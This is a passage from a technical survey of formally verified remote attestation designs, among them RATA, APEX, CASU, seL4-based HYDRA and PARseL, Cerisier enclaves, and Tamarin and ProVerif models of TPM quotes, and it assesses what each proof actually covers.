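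Few cheap chips have such a clock, so the other version uses the appraiser's challenges as timestamps. If program memory has changed since the last attestation, the circuit copies the next challenge into LMT before hashing begins. Otherwise LMT keeps the old challenge.

The following timeline shows both versions on an electricity meter. The challenges are 101 and 102 (real ones are 256 bits long).

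| Time | Event | Program | LMT with clock | LMT without clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Technician installs the approved program | Approved | Mon 09:00 | Empty |
| Mon 12:00 | Attestation, challenge 101 | Approved | Mon 09:00 | 101 |
| Tue 02:00 | Malware replaces the program | Altered | Tue 02:00 | 101, update pending |
| Thu 23:50 | Malware restores the approved program | Approved | Thu 23:50 | 101, update pending |
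| Fri 00:00 | Attestation, challenge 102 | Approved | Thu 23:50 | 102 |

Without RATA, Friday's report is a valid HMAC of the approved program under a fresh challenge, and the electricity company accepts almost three days of false readings. With RATA and a clock, the company sets *t*₀ to Monday noon, sees a change on Thursday and rejects the report. If the malware claims that the last change was on Monday at 09:00, the HMAC that the company computes with that time does not match the report's HMAC, which covers Thursday's time. With RATA but no clock, the company finds 102 where it expected 101, so it learns that the program changed after Monday's report, but not when.

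The clockless version works only if the device authenticates every challenge, which is an optional feature of VRASED. Otherwise the malware could restore the program and resend challenge 101 to the device, which would put the old value back into LMT. For the same reason, no challenge may repeat.

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues define security against such attacks as a game:

1. The appraiser chooses a time *t*₀.
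2. The adversary controls all the device's software and may run the attestation code at will.
3. At a later time *t*att, the adversary receives a challenge.
4. The adversary wins if the appraiser accepts a report for the approved content *M*, although AR differed from *M* at some moment between *t*₀ and *t*att.

Two theorems, one for each version, state that if VRASED is secure under its own game, no realistic adversary wins with more than negligible probability. After a forbidden change, LMT holds a later time or a newer challenge than the one in *M*. The device's memory therefore cannot equal *M*, so a report that the appraiser accepts must be a valid HMAC of content the device did not have, and producing one would win VRASED's game. The two theorems have written proofs, while NuSMV checked that the circuits obey their rules.

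A RATA report covers only changes made before the measurement. If malware changes the program a second after Friday's measurement, the appraiser finds out at the next report at the earliest. Someone who rewrites the program through a cable has to restart the chip, and De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues write that both versions update LMT at every restart. The clockless version has a rule that requires this, but the clock version's two rules mention only writes by the processor or DMA, so its protection depends on a remark in the text. The appraiser also could not tell a power cut from reprogramming, or whether someone had used the interruption to run other code.

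RATA's circuit is very small. The version with a clock adds 13 lookup tables and four registers to VRASED, and the version without one adds 57 lookup tables and 27 registers. RATA can also save time when the appraiser already knows the memory's content, because the appraiser then needs only a measurement of the 32 bytes in LMT, which takes about a tenth as long as measuring 4 KB. The theorems are about full measurements, and the argument for this shortcut is informal.

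Another theorem covers malware that moves from device to device. If every device in a group returns a valid report, the whole group was clean from the latest recorded change to the earliest request. For example, if two meters last changed at 09:00 and 10:00, and the requests went out at 12:00 and 12:05, both were clean from 10:00 to 12:00.

### APEX: proof of execution

Even an unbroken record of approved code on a device does not show that the code ran. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presented a design that produces evidence of execution. The paper called the design VAPE, but later papers, including the overview *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), call it APEX.

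SMART had tried to solve the problem by attesting a program and then jumping to its first instruction. This shows that the program started, but an interrupt or a restart could still stop it from finishing, and a DMA controller could change its output. APEX runs the program first and attests it afterwards:

1. The appraiser sends a challenge and the boundaries of two memory regions. The execution region, ER, holds the program, and the output region, OR, receives its result.
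2. Ordinary software copies these values into a region called METADATA and jumps to the program's first instruction, ERmin. The hardware then sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1.
3. The program runs to its last instruction, ERmax. If anything interferes, the hardware sets EXEC to 0.
4. VRASED's attestation code computes an HMAC over ER, OR and METADATA, which includes EXEC.
5. The appraiser computes the HMAC it expects from the approved program, the claimed output and EXEC = 1, and compares the two.

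Where VRASED's monitor would restart the chip, APEX merely clears the flag, so the device keeps working but cannot prove that run. Software cannot write to EXEC, because the designers left out the wires that would let it. Ten rules govern the flag, and these eight do most of the work:

| Event that clears or limits the flag | Formula |
|---|---|
| A change to the program | **G** { Mod(ER) → ¬EXEC } |
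| An early exit | **G** { (PC ∈ ER) ∧ ¬(**X**(PC) ∈ ER) → PC = ERmax ∨ ¬**X**(EXEC) } |
| Entry in the middle | **G** { ¬(PC ∈ ER) ∧ (**X**(PC) ∈ ER) → **X**(PC) = ERmin ∨ ¬**X**(EXEC) } |
| An interrupt | **G** { (PC ∈ ER) ∧ irq → ¬EXEC } |
| Outside writes to the output, or DMA during the run | **G** { [¬(PC ∈ ER) ∧ Wen ∧ (Daddr ∈ OR)] ∨ [DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ OR)] ∨ [(PC ∈ ER) ∧ DMAen] → ¬EXEC } |
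| A change to the boundaries or challenge | **G** { Mod(METADATA) → ¬EXEC } |
| A return from 0 to 1 | **G** { ¬EXEC ∧ **X**(EXEC) → **X**(PC = ERmin) } |
| A restart | **G** { reset → ¬EXEC } |

The rule on METADATA stops malware from answering a new challenge with an earlier, proper run of the program that left EXEC at 1. Storing the new challenge clears EXEC, and only a new run can set it again.

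The remaining rules clear the EXEC flag if a region's boundaries are in the wrong order or if ER overlaps the attestation code. The paper gives the overlap condition as ERmin ≤ CRmax ∨ ERmax > CRmax, which is true of every correctly ordered region and would always keep EXEC at 0. The prototype does produce proofs of execution, so the printed condition is presumably a misprint of the one NuSMV checked.

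Spot checked that the ten rules together imply the following statement about the whole design:

{ PC = ERmin ∧ [(PC ∈ ER ∧ ¬interrupt ∧ ¬reset ∧ ¬DMAen) **U** PC = ERmax] ∧ [(¬Mod(ER) ∧ ¬Mod(METADATA) ∧ (PC ∈ ER ∨ ¬Mod(OR))) **U** PC = CRmin] } **B** { EXEC ∧ PC ∈ CR }

The operator **B** means "before". If its right-hand side ever holds, its left-hand side held in some earlier state. So if the attestation code ever runs with EXEC at 1, the program must previously have run from start to finish without interference. Its code, boundaries and challenge must also have stayed the same until attestation began, and only the program can have written the output.

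This statement is weaker than the rules behind it. A device whose flag is never set to 1 would satisfy it, so it could not have exposed a mistake like the one in the printed overlap rule. One good run would also satisfy it for every later report, but the design avoids this weakness because the rules on METADATA and on the flag's return to 1 require a new run for each challenge.

In the security game for APEX, the adversary controls the device's software and receives a program *S* and a challenge. It wins if the appraiser accepts its response even though *S* did not run in full between the request and the response, or produced a different output. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues reduce this game to VRASED's in a written proof. They place ER, OR and METADATA inside the region that VRASED measures. If the claimed run did not happen, the code, output, boundaries, challenge or flag in memory must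 differ from what the appraiser expects. An accepted response would then be a valid HMAC of memory contents the device did not have, which VRASED's theorem rules out.

APEX adds 242 lookup tables (12%) and 14 registers (2%) to VRASED, plus nine bytes of memory. Programs run at full speed, and a proof that covers 8 KB takes about 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz. Model checking now takes three minutes and 280 MB instead of less than a second and 14 MB, because the regions' boundaries are now variables that the model checker must handle.

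The prototype is a fire sensor that reads temperature and humidity and can sound a buzzer. A valid proof shows that the approved code read the correct input pin and that the reported value came from that run. It does not rule out physical tampering, such as someone holding a lighter to the sensor. The program must also be self-contained, must not modify itself and must run without interrupts. APEX does not detect bugs in the program. If an attacker's input makes a faulty program execute its own instructions in the wrong order, the flag can stay at 1 as long as execution stays in ER until it exits at the last instruction.

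### PURE and CASU: controlled changes

RATA detects changes to the program, but an appraiser that finds malware also needs a way to remove it. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) extends VRASED, which proves what memory currently contains, to also prove that a device has installed an update, erased its memory or restarted. In sequence, these proofs show that the device has left its compromised state and started afresh with the new software. PURE adds 0.4% to the hardware, and its designers formally verified every change to VRASED's trusted components.

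*CASU* prevents unauthorized changes instead of reporting them. Its circuit restarts the chip if anything except the update code in ROM alters the approved program, or if the processor executes an instruction outside the program and the update code. The program cannot change between updates, so the appraiser does not need to keep attesting it. To install a new version, the appraiser sends it with an HMAC and a version number higher than the current one. The higher number stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known flaws. The device returns its own HMAC as a receipt.

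NuSMV checked both hardware rules, but not the roughly 140 lines of C that carry out the update. A bug in that code could install the wrong program or leave the device pointing to the wrong memory. CASU's threat model also excludes reprogramming through a cable, which RATA is meant to detect.

### Evidence about the path and about interrupted runs

Control-flow attestation addresses programs that run their instructions in the wrong order. The device records the program's jumps, calls and returns, and authenticates this log together with the code. Tiny-CFA, one such design, adds logging instructions to the program and runs it on APEX. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues explain that static attestation then confirms that nobody has removed those instructions.

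A compromised device could still withhold a log that reveals the compromise. ACFA, a 2023 design, therefore pauses the program until the appraiser has acknowledged each part of the log. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) presents CARAMEL, a successor that reduces the waiting. It divides the log in two, so the program can fill one half while separate hardware sends the other. In four test applications, programs took 49–71% longer to run with ACFA than with logging that doesn't guarantee delivery. CARAMEL added 25–41% with the same amount of log memory as ACFA, and 16–23% with twice as much. If the network stays blocked, the device eventually stops and waits, so an attacker can halt the program but cannot make it continue without a log.

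Machine-checked proofs cover only part of CARAMEL. It uses HACL*'s verified HMAC and VRASED's routines to authenticate the log and the appraiser's replies. Lengert and colleagues specify the new circuits in logical formulas but argue only informally that the complete design is secure. The verified parts can show that the log came from the device unaltered, but not that the new circuits handled every entry correctly before the device authenticated it.

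APEX bans interrupts, but a device with urgent tasks may not be able to suspend them. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a design that permits interrupts. PEARTS uses TrustZone-M, an Arm feature that divides a processor into a secure and a non-secure world. Whenever another task interrupts the program, PEARTS moves the program's memory into the secure world. It logs attempts to interfere and the length of every interruption, and the appraiser decides whether the delays were acceptable.

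PEARTS runs on an ordinary commercial chip with an unmodified operating system. With one task scheduled, the test programs took 11–20% longer. But Joia Neto and colleagues support its security with an informal analysis, and its 569 lines of trusted code have no machine-checked proof. PEARTS also does not build on VRASED, so it does not inherit VRASED's theorem or hardware model. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) applies proof of execution to neural networks on small devices, where the appraiser wants to know that a particular model produced a particular output.

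### What carries over when designs are combined

| Design | What it adds | Machine-checked | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATA | The program has not changed since *t*₀ | Circuit rules | Written reduction to VRASED |
| APEX | The program ran and produced this output | Circuit rules and what they jointly imply | Written reduction to VRASED |
| CASU | Only authorized updates change the program | Circuit rules | Tests of the update code |
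| CARAMEL | The appraiser receives the program's path | HMAC and routines reused from VRASED | Informal analysis |
| PEARTS | The program ran despite interrupts | None | Informal analysis |

Building on VRASED saves a great deal of work. APEX leaves the attestation code unchanged, so only its additions needed new proofs. RATA and APEX also depend on everything that VRASED's theorem depends on, including the handwritten steps in its proof and the axioms about the processor. A single flaw could therefore affect several designs at once. If the chip could write to memory without the monitored signals showing it, RATA would miss the change, APEX would leave its flag at 1, and CASU would not restart the chip.

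RATA also assumes that the processor never executes instructions from data memory. If it could, malware might run there without modifying program memory, and LMT would not change. The clock-based version also needs a clock that malware cannot alter.

A guarantee does not automatically hold when a design is moved to another base or combined with another extension. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues ran RATA on Sancus almost without modification, but they state that their theorems do not apply there because Sancus has no formal security model. They also combined RATA with APEX and Tiny-CFA to make repeated proofs more efficient, and they report a working implementation of the combination but no theorem about it. CARAMEL changes the condition under which ACFA's log counts as full, so any proof about ACFA's original circuit would need to be checked again for the new one.

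## Theorem-prover proofs for microkernels, enclaves and capability machines

NuSMV could examine every state of VRASED's small monitor, but larger computers have far too many states for that. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and a phone has millions of kilobytes. A proof about such a machine must also cover every program an attacker might write, however long.

Theorem provers can handle both problems by induction. A researcher defines the safe states and proves, for each kind of instruction, that executing it in a safe state leads to another safe state, so no program that starts in a safe state can reach an unsafe one. The number of cases depends on how many kinds of instruction there are, not on the amount of memory.

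### Attestation on the seL4 microkernel

A microkernel is an operating system reduced to the few functions that need full control of the processor, such as dividing memory between programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Proofs in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL show that the machine code of the microkernel seL4 does only what its abstract specification allows. A program on seL4 needs a capability, an unforgeable token, for each piece of memory or other resource it uses. Further proofs show that no program can read or change anything without a capability that permits it.

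*HYDRA* (Eldefrawy, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) used these guarantees in place of the custom circuits in SMART. seL4 starts HYDRA's attestation program first. The program holds the secret key and gives no other program a capability to its memory, so seL4's isolation protects the key. It also runs at the highest priority, so no other program can interrupt it. At startup, code in ROM checks the signature on seL4, and seL4 then compares the attestation program with a stored hash. HYDRA runs on an unmodified commercial board and can attest 10 MB in under half a second.

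However, seL4's proof covers only the kernel, which accounts for 9,142 of the 105,360 lines of C in HYDRA's prototype. Nobody verified the attestation program, the libraries or the network software, and Eldefrawy and colleagues argue informally that the combination is secure. Their argument depends partly on someone inspecting the attestation program, for instance to confirm that it starts every other program at a lower priority. The argument does not apply to one of their timing tests, in which they gave all programs the highest priority so that the processor would share its time fairly.

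seL4's proof also has assumptions of its own, and Eldefrawy and colleagues list six:

- The kernel's assembly code is correct.
- The hardware follows its specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the caches and the address-translation hardware correctly.
- The boot code loads seL4 correctly.
- DMA is off, or the devices that use it are trustworthy.
- Timing does not leak secrets.

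*PARseL* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to HYDRA, explains why HYDRA's attestation program would be hard to verify. The program starts every application and holds capabilities to all available memory, so a single bug in it could undo seL4's isolation. It also has to change whenever the applications do.

PARseL therefore divides the work. At startup, a root process starts the applications, hashes their code, passes the hashes to a small signing process and shuts down. When an application later forwards a challenge, the signing process returns

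Sign(*K*, Hash(*Chal* ‖ *pk* ‖ *m*))

where *m* is the hash of that application's code and *pk* is a public key that the application supplies. The appraiser can use *pk* to open an encrypted connection to the attested application. seL4 labels each message with its sender, so an application cannot obtain a signature on another application's hash.

| Part of PARseL | Lines of C | Support |
|---|---|---|
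| Cryptography in the signing process | about 3,000 | Verified in F* (HACL*) |
| Main loop of the signing process | about 200 | Verified in F*, with seL4's behavior as axioms |
| Rest of the signing process | about 100 | None |
| Root process | about 600 | None |
| seL4's libraries for ordinary programs | not counted | None |
| Secure boot | not counted | Assumption |

The F* proof shows that the main loop computes the formula above, stays within its memory and does not leak the key through timing. It isn't mechanically connected to seL4's proof, because F* and Isabelle/HOL are separate systems. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the axioms for seL4's system calls in F* by hand. No machine check would reveal an error in these axioms, as with the handwritten steps in VRASED's proof.

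PARseL also computes its hashes at startup, so a later report is accurate only if the application's code has not changed since. The root process is supposed to prevent such changes by denying every application permission to write to its own code, but it is one of the unverified parts.

### Boot code and firmware

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is an industry standard for measured boot, and a verified implementation of it addresses part of what seL4's proof assumes. The first program to run has access to a master secret. It measures the next program, derives a new secret from the master secret and the measurement, and locks the master secret until the next hardware reset. The second program uses the new secret and a measurement of the third program to derive a key pair, which the third program can use to attest itself. If an attacker alters the second program, the altered program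 receives a different secret and cannot recreate the key pair that the appraiser expects.

DICE* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) is an implementation of the DICE standard verified in F*. The proofs show that it computes what the standard requires, makes no memory errors and does not leak secrets through timing or caches. It includes a verified library for creating certificates in a subset of the X.509 format. On a commercial microcontroller, its code size and boot time differed little or not at all from those of an unverified implementation. Its security still depends on the hardware lock, because a proof about software cannot show that the lock works.

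In 2024 slides, Mihalcea noted that the DICE Protection Environment, a newer DICE specification, was still being standardized and could benefit from formal modelling.

Firmware does much more on servers. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) relies on it to protect virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, from the cloud provider's own software. In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) verified this firmware in Coq, a theorem prover since renamed Rocq. They first proved that the C and assembly code implements its specification, then that the specification behaves like an idealized machine in which outsiders can neither read nor change a realm's data. Their model assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine.

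This theorem concerns isolation, not whether an attestation report is authentic or fresh. It also may not cover the firmware on a current server. Help Net Security's *The first formal verification of a prototype of Arm CCA firmware* (2022) describes the verified code as a prototype, and Columbia Engineering's *New Computing Architecture Protects Sensitive Private Data* explains that researchers have to adapt the proofs when the firmware changes. In 2024 slides, Arm asked whether the existing guarantees could be trusted and described an effort to reproduce them.

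### Copland: evidence from several components

The hash of a program is unreliable if malware controls the program that computed it. In layered attestation, a machine therefore measures several components in a fixed order, for example the kernel first and then an application whose measurement depends on the kernel. If the machine measured the application first, malware in the kernel could falsify that measurement and then restore the kernel before the machine measured it.

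Copland is a language for stating which component measures which, in what order, and who signs the results. Its designers defined it both by the order of events that a protocol allows and by the steps a machine takes to run it, and proved in Coq that every run respects the allowed order. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (Petz and Alexander, 2020) later verified a compiler for Copland and a virtual machine that runs the compiled protocols, proving that the resulting events and evidence match the language's definition.

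The proof guarantees that the attestation manager, the program that runs the protocol, calls the right measuring programs in the right order, but not that those programs measure correctly. According to SoS-VO's *Trusted Computing Through Layering Attestation*, a page from a US security research network, the group's MAESTRO tools build complete attestation systems around Copland. Their components are verified or generated from formal specifications "with few exceptions".

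The group has tried the tools on a cross-domain system, which controls the flow of data between networks with different security levels. In *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System* (Alexander, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), the attestation manager checks the Linux kernel and its access rules first, then the cross-domain system's programs and configuration files. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* reports that the demonstration works and detects "a broad collection of simple attacks". The demonstration's measuring programs are in Rust, and it compares files with hashes it recorded during a special setup boot. If malware was already present at that boot, the reference hashes could be wrong and the verified manager would not detect this.

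Keeping such proofs up to date is also a problem here. A 2024 SoS-VO status report lists a case study on using large language models to repair Copland's proofs, along with a paper on verified configuration of attestation managers. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest paper, defines attestation as evidence that a remote system is worthy of trust, which is broader than a list of the software on it.

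### Cerisier: what an enclave's identity implies

An appraiser who learns an enclave's identity usually wants to know what the enclave will do. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program logic that supports inferring an enclave's behaviour from its identity when trusted, attested and hostile code share a machine. A program logic is a set of rules for proving what a program does from its text.

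Their logic applies to a mathematical model of a capability machine, a computer whose processor enforces capabilities itself instead of leaving them to a kernel. The model is loosely based on CHERI-RISC-V, a processor design with such capabilities. A capability in the model has the form (*p*, *b*, *e*, *a*), where *p* is a permission, *b* and *e* are the bounds of a memory region, and *a* is the address it points to. For example, (RW, 100, 110, 104) lets a program read and write addresses 100 to 109 and points to 104. The program can shrink the region or drop the write permission, but no instruction lets it enlarge the region or regain the permission, and it cannot use an ordinary number to access memory.

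An entry capability permits only a jump to one fixed instruction, much like VRASED's entry rule. A sealing capability serves as a signature without using cryptography. Each seal has a number, and a program that holds the capability for seal 7 can lock a value so that nobody can alter it. The program can also give others a weaker capability that opens values locked with seal 7 but cannot lock new ones.

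Any program, including a hostile one, can ask the machine to turn a piece of code into an enclave. The machine then does the following:

1. It searches all registers and memory for other capabilities that overlap the enclave's code or data, and refuses to continue if it finds any.
2. It creates two new seals, one for encryption and one for signing, and puts the capability for them in the enclave's data region.
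3. It computes the enclave's identity, *I* = hash(*b*) ‖ hash(code), where *b* is the address at which the code region starts. The identity does not cover the data region.
4. It records *I* in a table that software cannot write to, and returns an entry capability for the enclave's first instruction.

To attest an enclave, another program gives the machine a seal's number, and the machine looks up the identity of the enclave that owns the seal.

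#### The outsourced computation

In the simplest of the paper's three examples, a trusted client has to go through hostile code to get the result of a computation whose correct answer is 42.

1. The client calls the hostile code.
2. The hostile code starts the enclave, which receives, say, seals 6 and 7.
3. The enclave computes 42 and locks it with seal 7. It returns the locked value and a capability that can only open seal 7.
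4. The hostile code passes both to the client.
5. The client asks the machine which identity owns seal 7. It stops unless the answer equals the identity that it computed in advance from the enclave's published code.
6. The client opens the value and asserts that it is 42.

Rousseau and colleagues prove that this assertion never fails, whatever the hostile code does. The table shows how the machine defeats some obvious attacks.

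| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the enclave's code so that it returns 43 | The identity differs, and the client stops at step 5 |
| Lock 43 with a seal from a different enclave | The table gives that enclave's identity, and the client stops |
| Keep a capability to the enclave's memory in order to steal seal 7 | The search finds the capability, and the enclave does not start |
| Jump past the enclave's first instruction | The entry capability does not allow it |
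| Return nothing | The client gets no answer, and the theorem does not promise one |

The possible attacks cannot all be listed, so the proof relies on a theorem about arbitrary code, which Rousseau and colleagues call a universal contract. The theorem depends on a definition of which values are safe to share with an attacker. A number is always safe. A capability to read and write memory is safe if everything in that memory is safe and stays so, and an entry capability is safe if the code it invokes is safe to run. Under this contract, if every register holds a safe value, the machine can run any code without violating the conditions the researcher has set.

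Before using the contract, the researcher chooses a property *P* for each enclave identity of interest. In the example, *P*(*v*) means *v* = 42. The researcher then has to prove that the enclave's code locks only values with this property and never gives away the power to apply its seal. This is an ordinary proof about known code. From then on, the client can reason as follows:

if the owner of seal *s* has identity *I*, and *v* came locked with *s*, then *P*(*v*)

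*P* can be much more useful than "equals 42". For a proof checker in an enclave, *P* might be the property that every signed permit names an action whose proof the checker accepted.

Most of the contract's proof goes through the instructions one by one. The hardest case is the instruction that starts an enclave, because code that belonged to the attacker becomes trusted partway through the run. This case takes about 2,000 of the development's roughly 35,000 lines of Rocq.

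The other examples are harder. In one, two enclaves attest each other. Neither can contain the other's full identity, since each identity would then depend on the other. Each instead carries a table of both programs' hashes, computed without the table, and uses it to compute the other's full identity at run time. In the third example, one enclave reads a sensor, and a second attests the first and doubles the reading.

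#### What the model omits

Cerisier covers only local attestation, in which the client and the enclave share a machine and the client can query the processor's table directly. A client on another machine would need a signed report, which Rousseau and colleagues leave for future work because it requires a model of cryptography. They also assume that different memory contents never have the same hash, which no real hash function can guarantee.

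The model has no input or output, so a memory cell stands in for the sensor. The final theorem assumes that the machine starts in a good state, for example after a correct boot. A manufacturer would have to show separately that a physical chip behaves like the model. Searching the whole memory is slow, although the designers of the enclave instructions consider this acceptable for some embedded systems.

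### A machine-checked proof about forgery

Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) study signed reports in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*. Their 2,356-line development uses SSProve, a Rocq library for computational proofs. They aim to replace the kind of handwritten reduction that VRASED relies on with a machine-checked one.

In their model, the device hashes its state together with the appraiser's challenge and signs the hash. The proof compares a real system, which checks signatures in the normal way, with an ideal one, which keeps a list of all the signatures that the device has issued and accepts nothing else. A forgery would pass in the real system and fail in the ideal one, so an adversary who can forge can tell the two apart. An adversary's advantage measures how well it can do this. Zain and colleagues prove that

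advantage against attestation ≤ advantage against the signature scheme

Attestation in this model is therefore at least as hard to forge as the signatures it uses. If the adversary can submit its own signatures for checking, the proof also assumes that the hash function never gives the same value for two different inputs. Like other computational proofs, it does not prove that the signature scheme itself is secure.

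Zain and colleagues also claim a stronger result, that the advantage is exactly zero. This result concerns a protocol that signs a message and immediately checks the same signature, so the adversary never gets to submit a forgery. The proof uses only the fact that genuine signatures pass the check, so the theorem would also hold for a scheme that accepted every signature, even though anyone could forge its reports. The result is therefore no evidence that the protocol resists forgery, and the case for security depends on the inequality and the strength of the signature scheme.

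Zain and colleagues acknowledge that the proof of the zero result also has a gap. In SSProve, they could not connect their assumption about genuine signatures to the step that generates the keys. The model also keeps the device's state constant, so unlike VRASED's definition of soundness, it does not cover malware that moves or erases itself during a measurement.

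## Symbolic analysis and how it applies to TPM quotes

Zain and colleagues proved an inequality about forged signatures. It does not cover replay attacks, such as an owner resending Monday's message on Tuesday, because every signature in them is genuine. Symbolic analysis treats the cryptography as perfect and looks for attacks of this kind.

### A quote in five rules

Tamarin, one of the two best-known tools for this work, represents each message as a term, an expression built from names and functions. In the model below, *n* is a nonce, *k* is a TPM's private attestation key, and pk(*k*) is the matching public key. The term h(*p*) is the hash of a program *p*, and sign(*m*, *k*) is a signature on *m*. Tamarin never computes a real hash or signature. The functions have only the properties that the modeller states as equations, and this model needs just one:

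verify(sign(*m*, *k*), *m*, pk(*k*)) = true

No equation turns sign(*m*, *k*) or pk(*k*) back into *k*, so no attacker in the model can recover the key from them.

The rules below use a notation close to Tamarin's. Each rule needs the facts on its left, records the event in the middle and creates the facts on its right.

```
Make:      [ Fr(k) ] --[ ]-> [ !Key(k), !Genuine(pk(k)), Reg(k, zero), Out(pk(k)) ]
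Boot:      [ Reg(k, v), In(p) ] --[ Booted(pk(k), p) ]-> [ Reg(k, h(p)) ]
Challenge: [ !Genuine(T), Fr(n) ] --[ Asked(T, n) ]-> [ Waiting(T, n), Out(n) ]
Quote:     [ !Key(k), Reg(k, v), In(n) ] --[ Quoted(pk(k), n, v) ]-> [ Reg(k, v), Out(<n, v, sign(<n, v>, k)>) ]
Accept:    [ Waiting(T, n), In(<n, v, s>), verify(s, <n, v>, T) = true ] --[ Accepted(T, n, v) ]-> [ ]
```

Fr supplies a value that nobody has used before, In receives messages from the network, and Out sends them. A fact with an exclamation mark is permanent. Any other fact disappears when a rule uses it, so the register fact Reg(*k*, *v*) never has two values at once. Describing a system as a collection of facts that rules replace is called multiset rewriting.

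Boot represents measured boot. The owner may choose any program, and the register receives its hash. This assumes that the boot code measures the program correctly. A real quote covers several registers. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) models it as a signed term containing the nonce, a list of registers and a list of their values. In much the same way, *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses Tamarin's built-in signatures and hashes to model TPM signatures over evidence and hashes of an application's code.

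Tamarin has built-in rules for the adversary, who learns everything sent to Out, can create fresh values, and can apply any function to terms already known. Everything received through In comes from the adversary, who therefore controls the network.

### Agreement, freshness and a replay

A lemma is a property that the modeller asks Tamarin to prove. The two lemmas below must hold in every possible run. In them, @*t* means "at time *t*".

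- **Agreement:** Accepted(*T*, *n*, *v*)@*t*₃ ⇒ ∃ *t*₂. Quoted(*T*, *n*, *v*)@*t*₂ ∧ *t*₂ < *t*₃
- **Freshness:** Accepted(*T*, *n*, *v*)@*t*₃ ⇒ ∃ *t*₁, *t*₂. Asked(*T*, *n*)@*t*₁ ∧ Quoted(*T*, *n*, *v*)@*t*₂ ∧ *t*₁ < *t*₂ ∧ *t*₂ < *t*₃

Under agreement, the appraiser accepts only what the TPM really signed. Freshness adds that the TPM signed it after the appraiser sent the challenge.

Tamarin proves freshness by working backwards from a run assumed to violate it. In that run, the appraiser accepted a valid signature on (*n*, *v*). The adversary cannot have made the signature, because *k* never goes to Out, so the Quote rule must have produced it. That rule received *n* from the adversary, who could have learned *n* only from the Challenge rule. The challenge therefore came before the quote, which contradicts the assumption.

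This argument doesn't depend on how many TPMs, challenges or quotes exist, so the result holds for an unlimited number of simultaneous sessions. In *Security Verification of Hardware-enabled Attestation Protocols*, Zhang, Szefer and Lee (2012) checked the same exchange with Murphi, a model checker for finite systems. Their model labels any value that an untrusted component relays as "good", "bad" or "old", and requires four conditions to hold when the customer accepts the report. All four held, but only for the finite set of states in the model. They also had to include the "old" label to model replay, whereas a Tamarin adversary can replay any message by default.

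Now suppose a designer removes the nonce from the signed message:

```
Quote:     [ !Key(k), Reg(k, v) ] --[ Quoted(pk(k), v) ]-> [ Reg(k, v), Out(<v, sign(v, k)>) ]
Accept:    [ Waiting(T, n), In(<v, s>), verify(s, v, T) = true ] --[ Accepted(T, n, v) ]-> [ ]
```

With Quoted(*T*, *v*) in place of Quoted(*T*, *n*, *v*), agreement still holds, because the TPM did sign *v* at some point. Freshness fails, and Tamarin would return a run like this one as a counterexample:

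| Step | Rule | Event | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make | none | Learns the public key *T* |
| 2 | Boot | Booted(*T*, good) | Starts the certified checker |
| 3 | Quote | Quoted(*T*, h(good)) | Keeps a copy of the quote |
| 4 | Boot | Booted(*T*, bad) | Starts the imitation |
| 5 | Challenge | Asked(*T*, *n*) | Ignores the challenge |
| 6 | Accept | Accepted(*T*, *n*, h(good)) | Sends the copy from step 3 |

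Steps 2 and 4 make the attack harmful, but freshness fails even without them, so Tamarin might return a shorter run in which the TPM signs the register's initial value. If the modeller had stated only the agreement property, Tamarin would have proved it even though the protocol allows replay.

Even with the nonce, the adversary can boot the imitation between Quote and Accept, and neither lemma rules this out. A lemma that required the register to still contain *v* at acceptance would fail, and the counterexample would be an instance of the TOCTOU gap.

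### How ProVerif differs

ProVerif, the other well-known tool, describes each participant as a small program in a language called the applied pi calculus. The appraiser would look roughly like this:

```
!( new n; event Asked(T, n); out(c, n); in(c, (=n, v, s));
   if verify(s, (n, v), T) = true then event Accepted(T, n, v) )
```

Here the exclamation mark means that any number of copies may run in parallel, and *c* is the public network.

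ProVerif translates such programs into logical clauses of the form "if the adversary knows these terms, it can learn that one". By default the clauses do not record how many times a step has happened, so a message that a program receives once may count as available repeatedly. This over-approximation adds behaviour that the real protocol lacks but removes none. A proof in ProVerif is therefore reliable, but an attack it reports may be impossible in the real protocol.

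State makes the problem worse. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann, 2026) describes a program that automatically converts Tamarin models to ProVerif. ProVerif can store values in tables, but a process cannot delete or replace an entry. If a table represented a TPM register, it would still contain the certified checker's fingerprint, c41e, after the owner had booted the imitation. The model's TPM could then sign c41e with Tuesday's nonce, which no working TPM would do. To prevent such errors, Morio and colleagues give each entry a unique identifier and forbid a second use of it. When they turned this feature off, 20 of 256 comparable results became false counterexamples.

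When ProVerif finds an attack in its clauses, it tries to reconstruct the attack as a real run of the protocol. If that fails, it reports that the property "cannot be proved", which leaves open whether an attack exists. Tamarin has no equivalent verdict because its search is exact. It finds either a proof or a run of the model that violates the property, or it continues until it runs out of time or memory. The modeller may then guide the search by hand or supply helper lemmas, which are intermediate results that shorten it.

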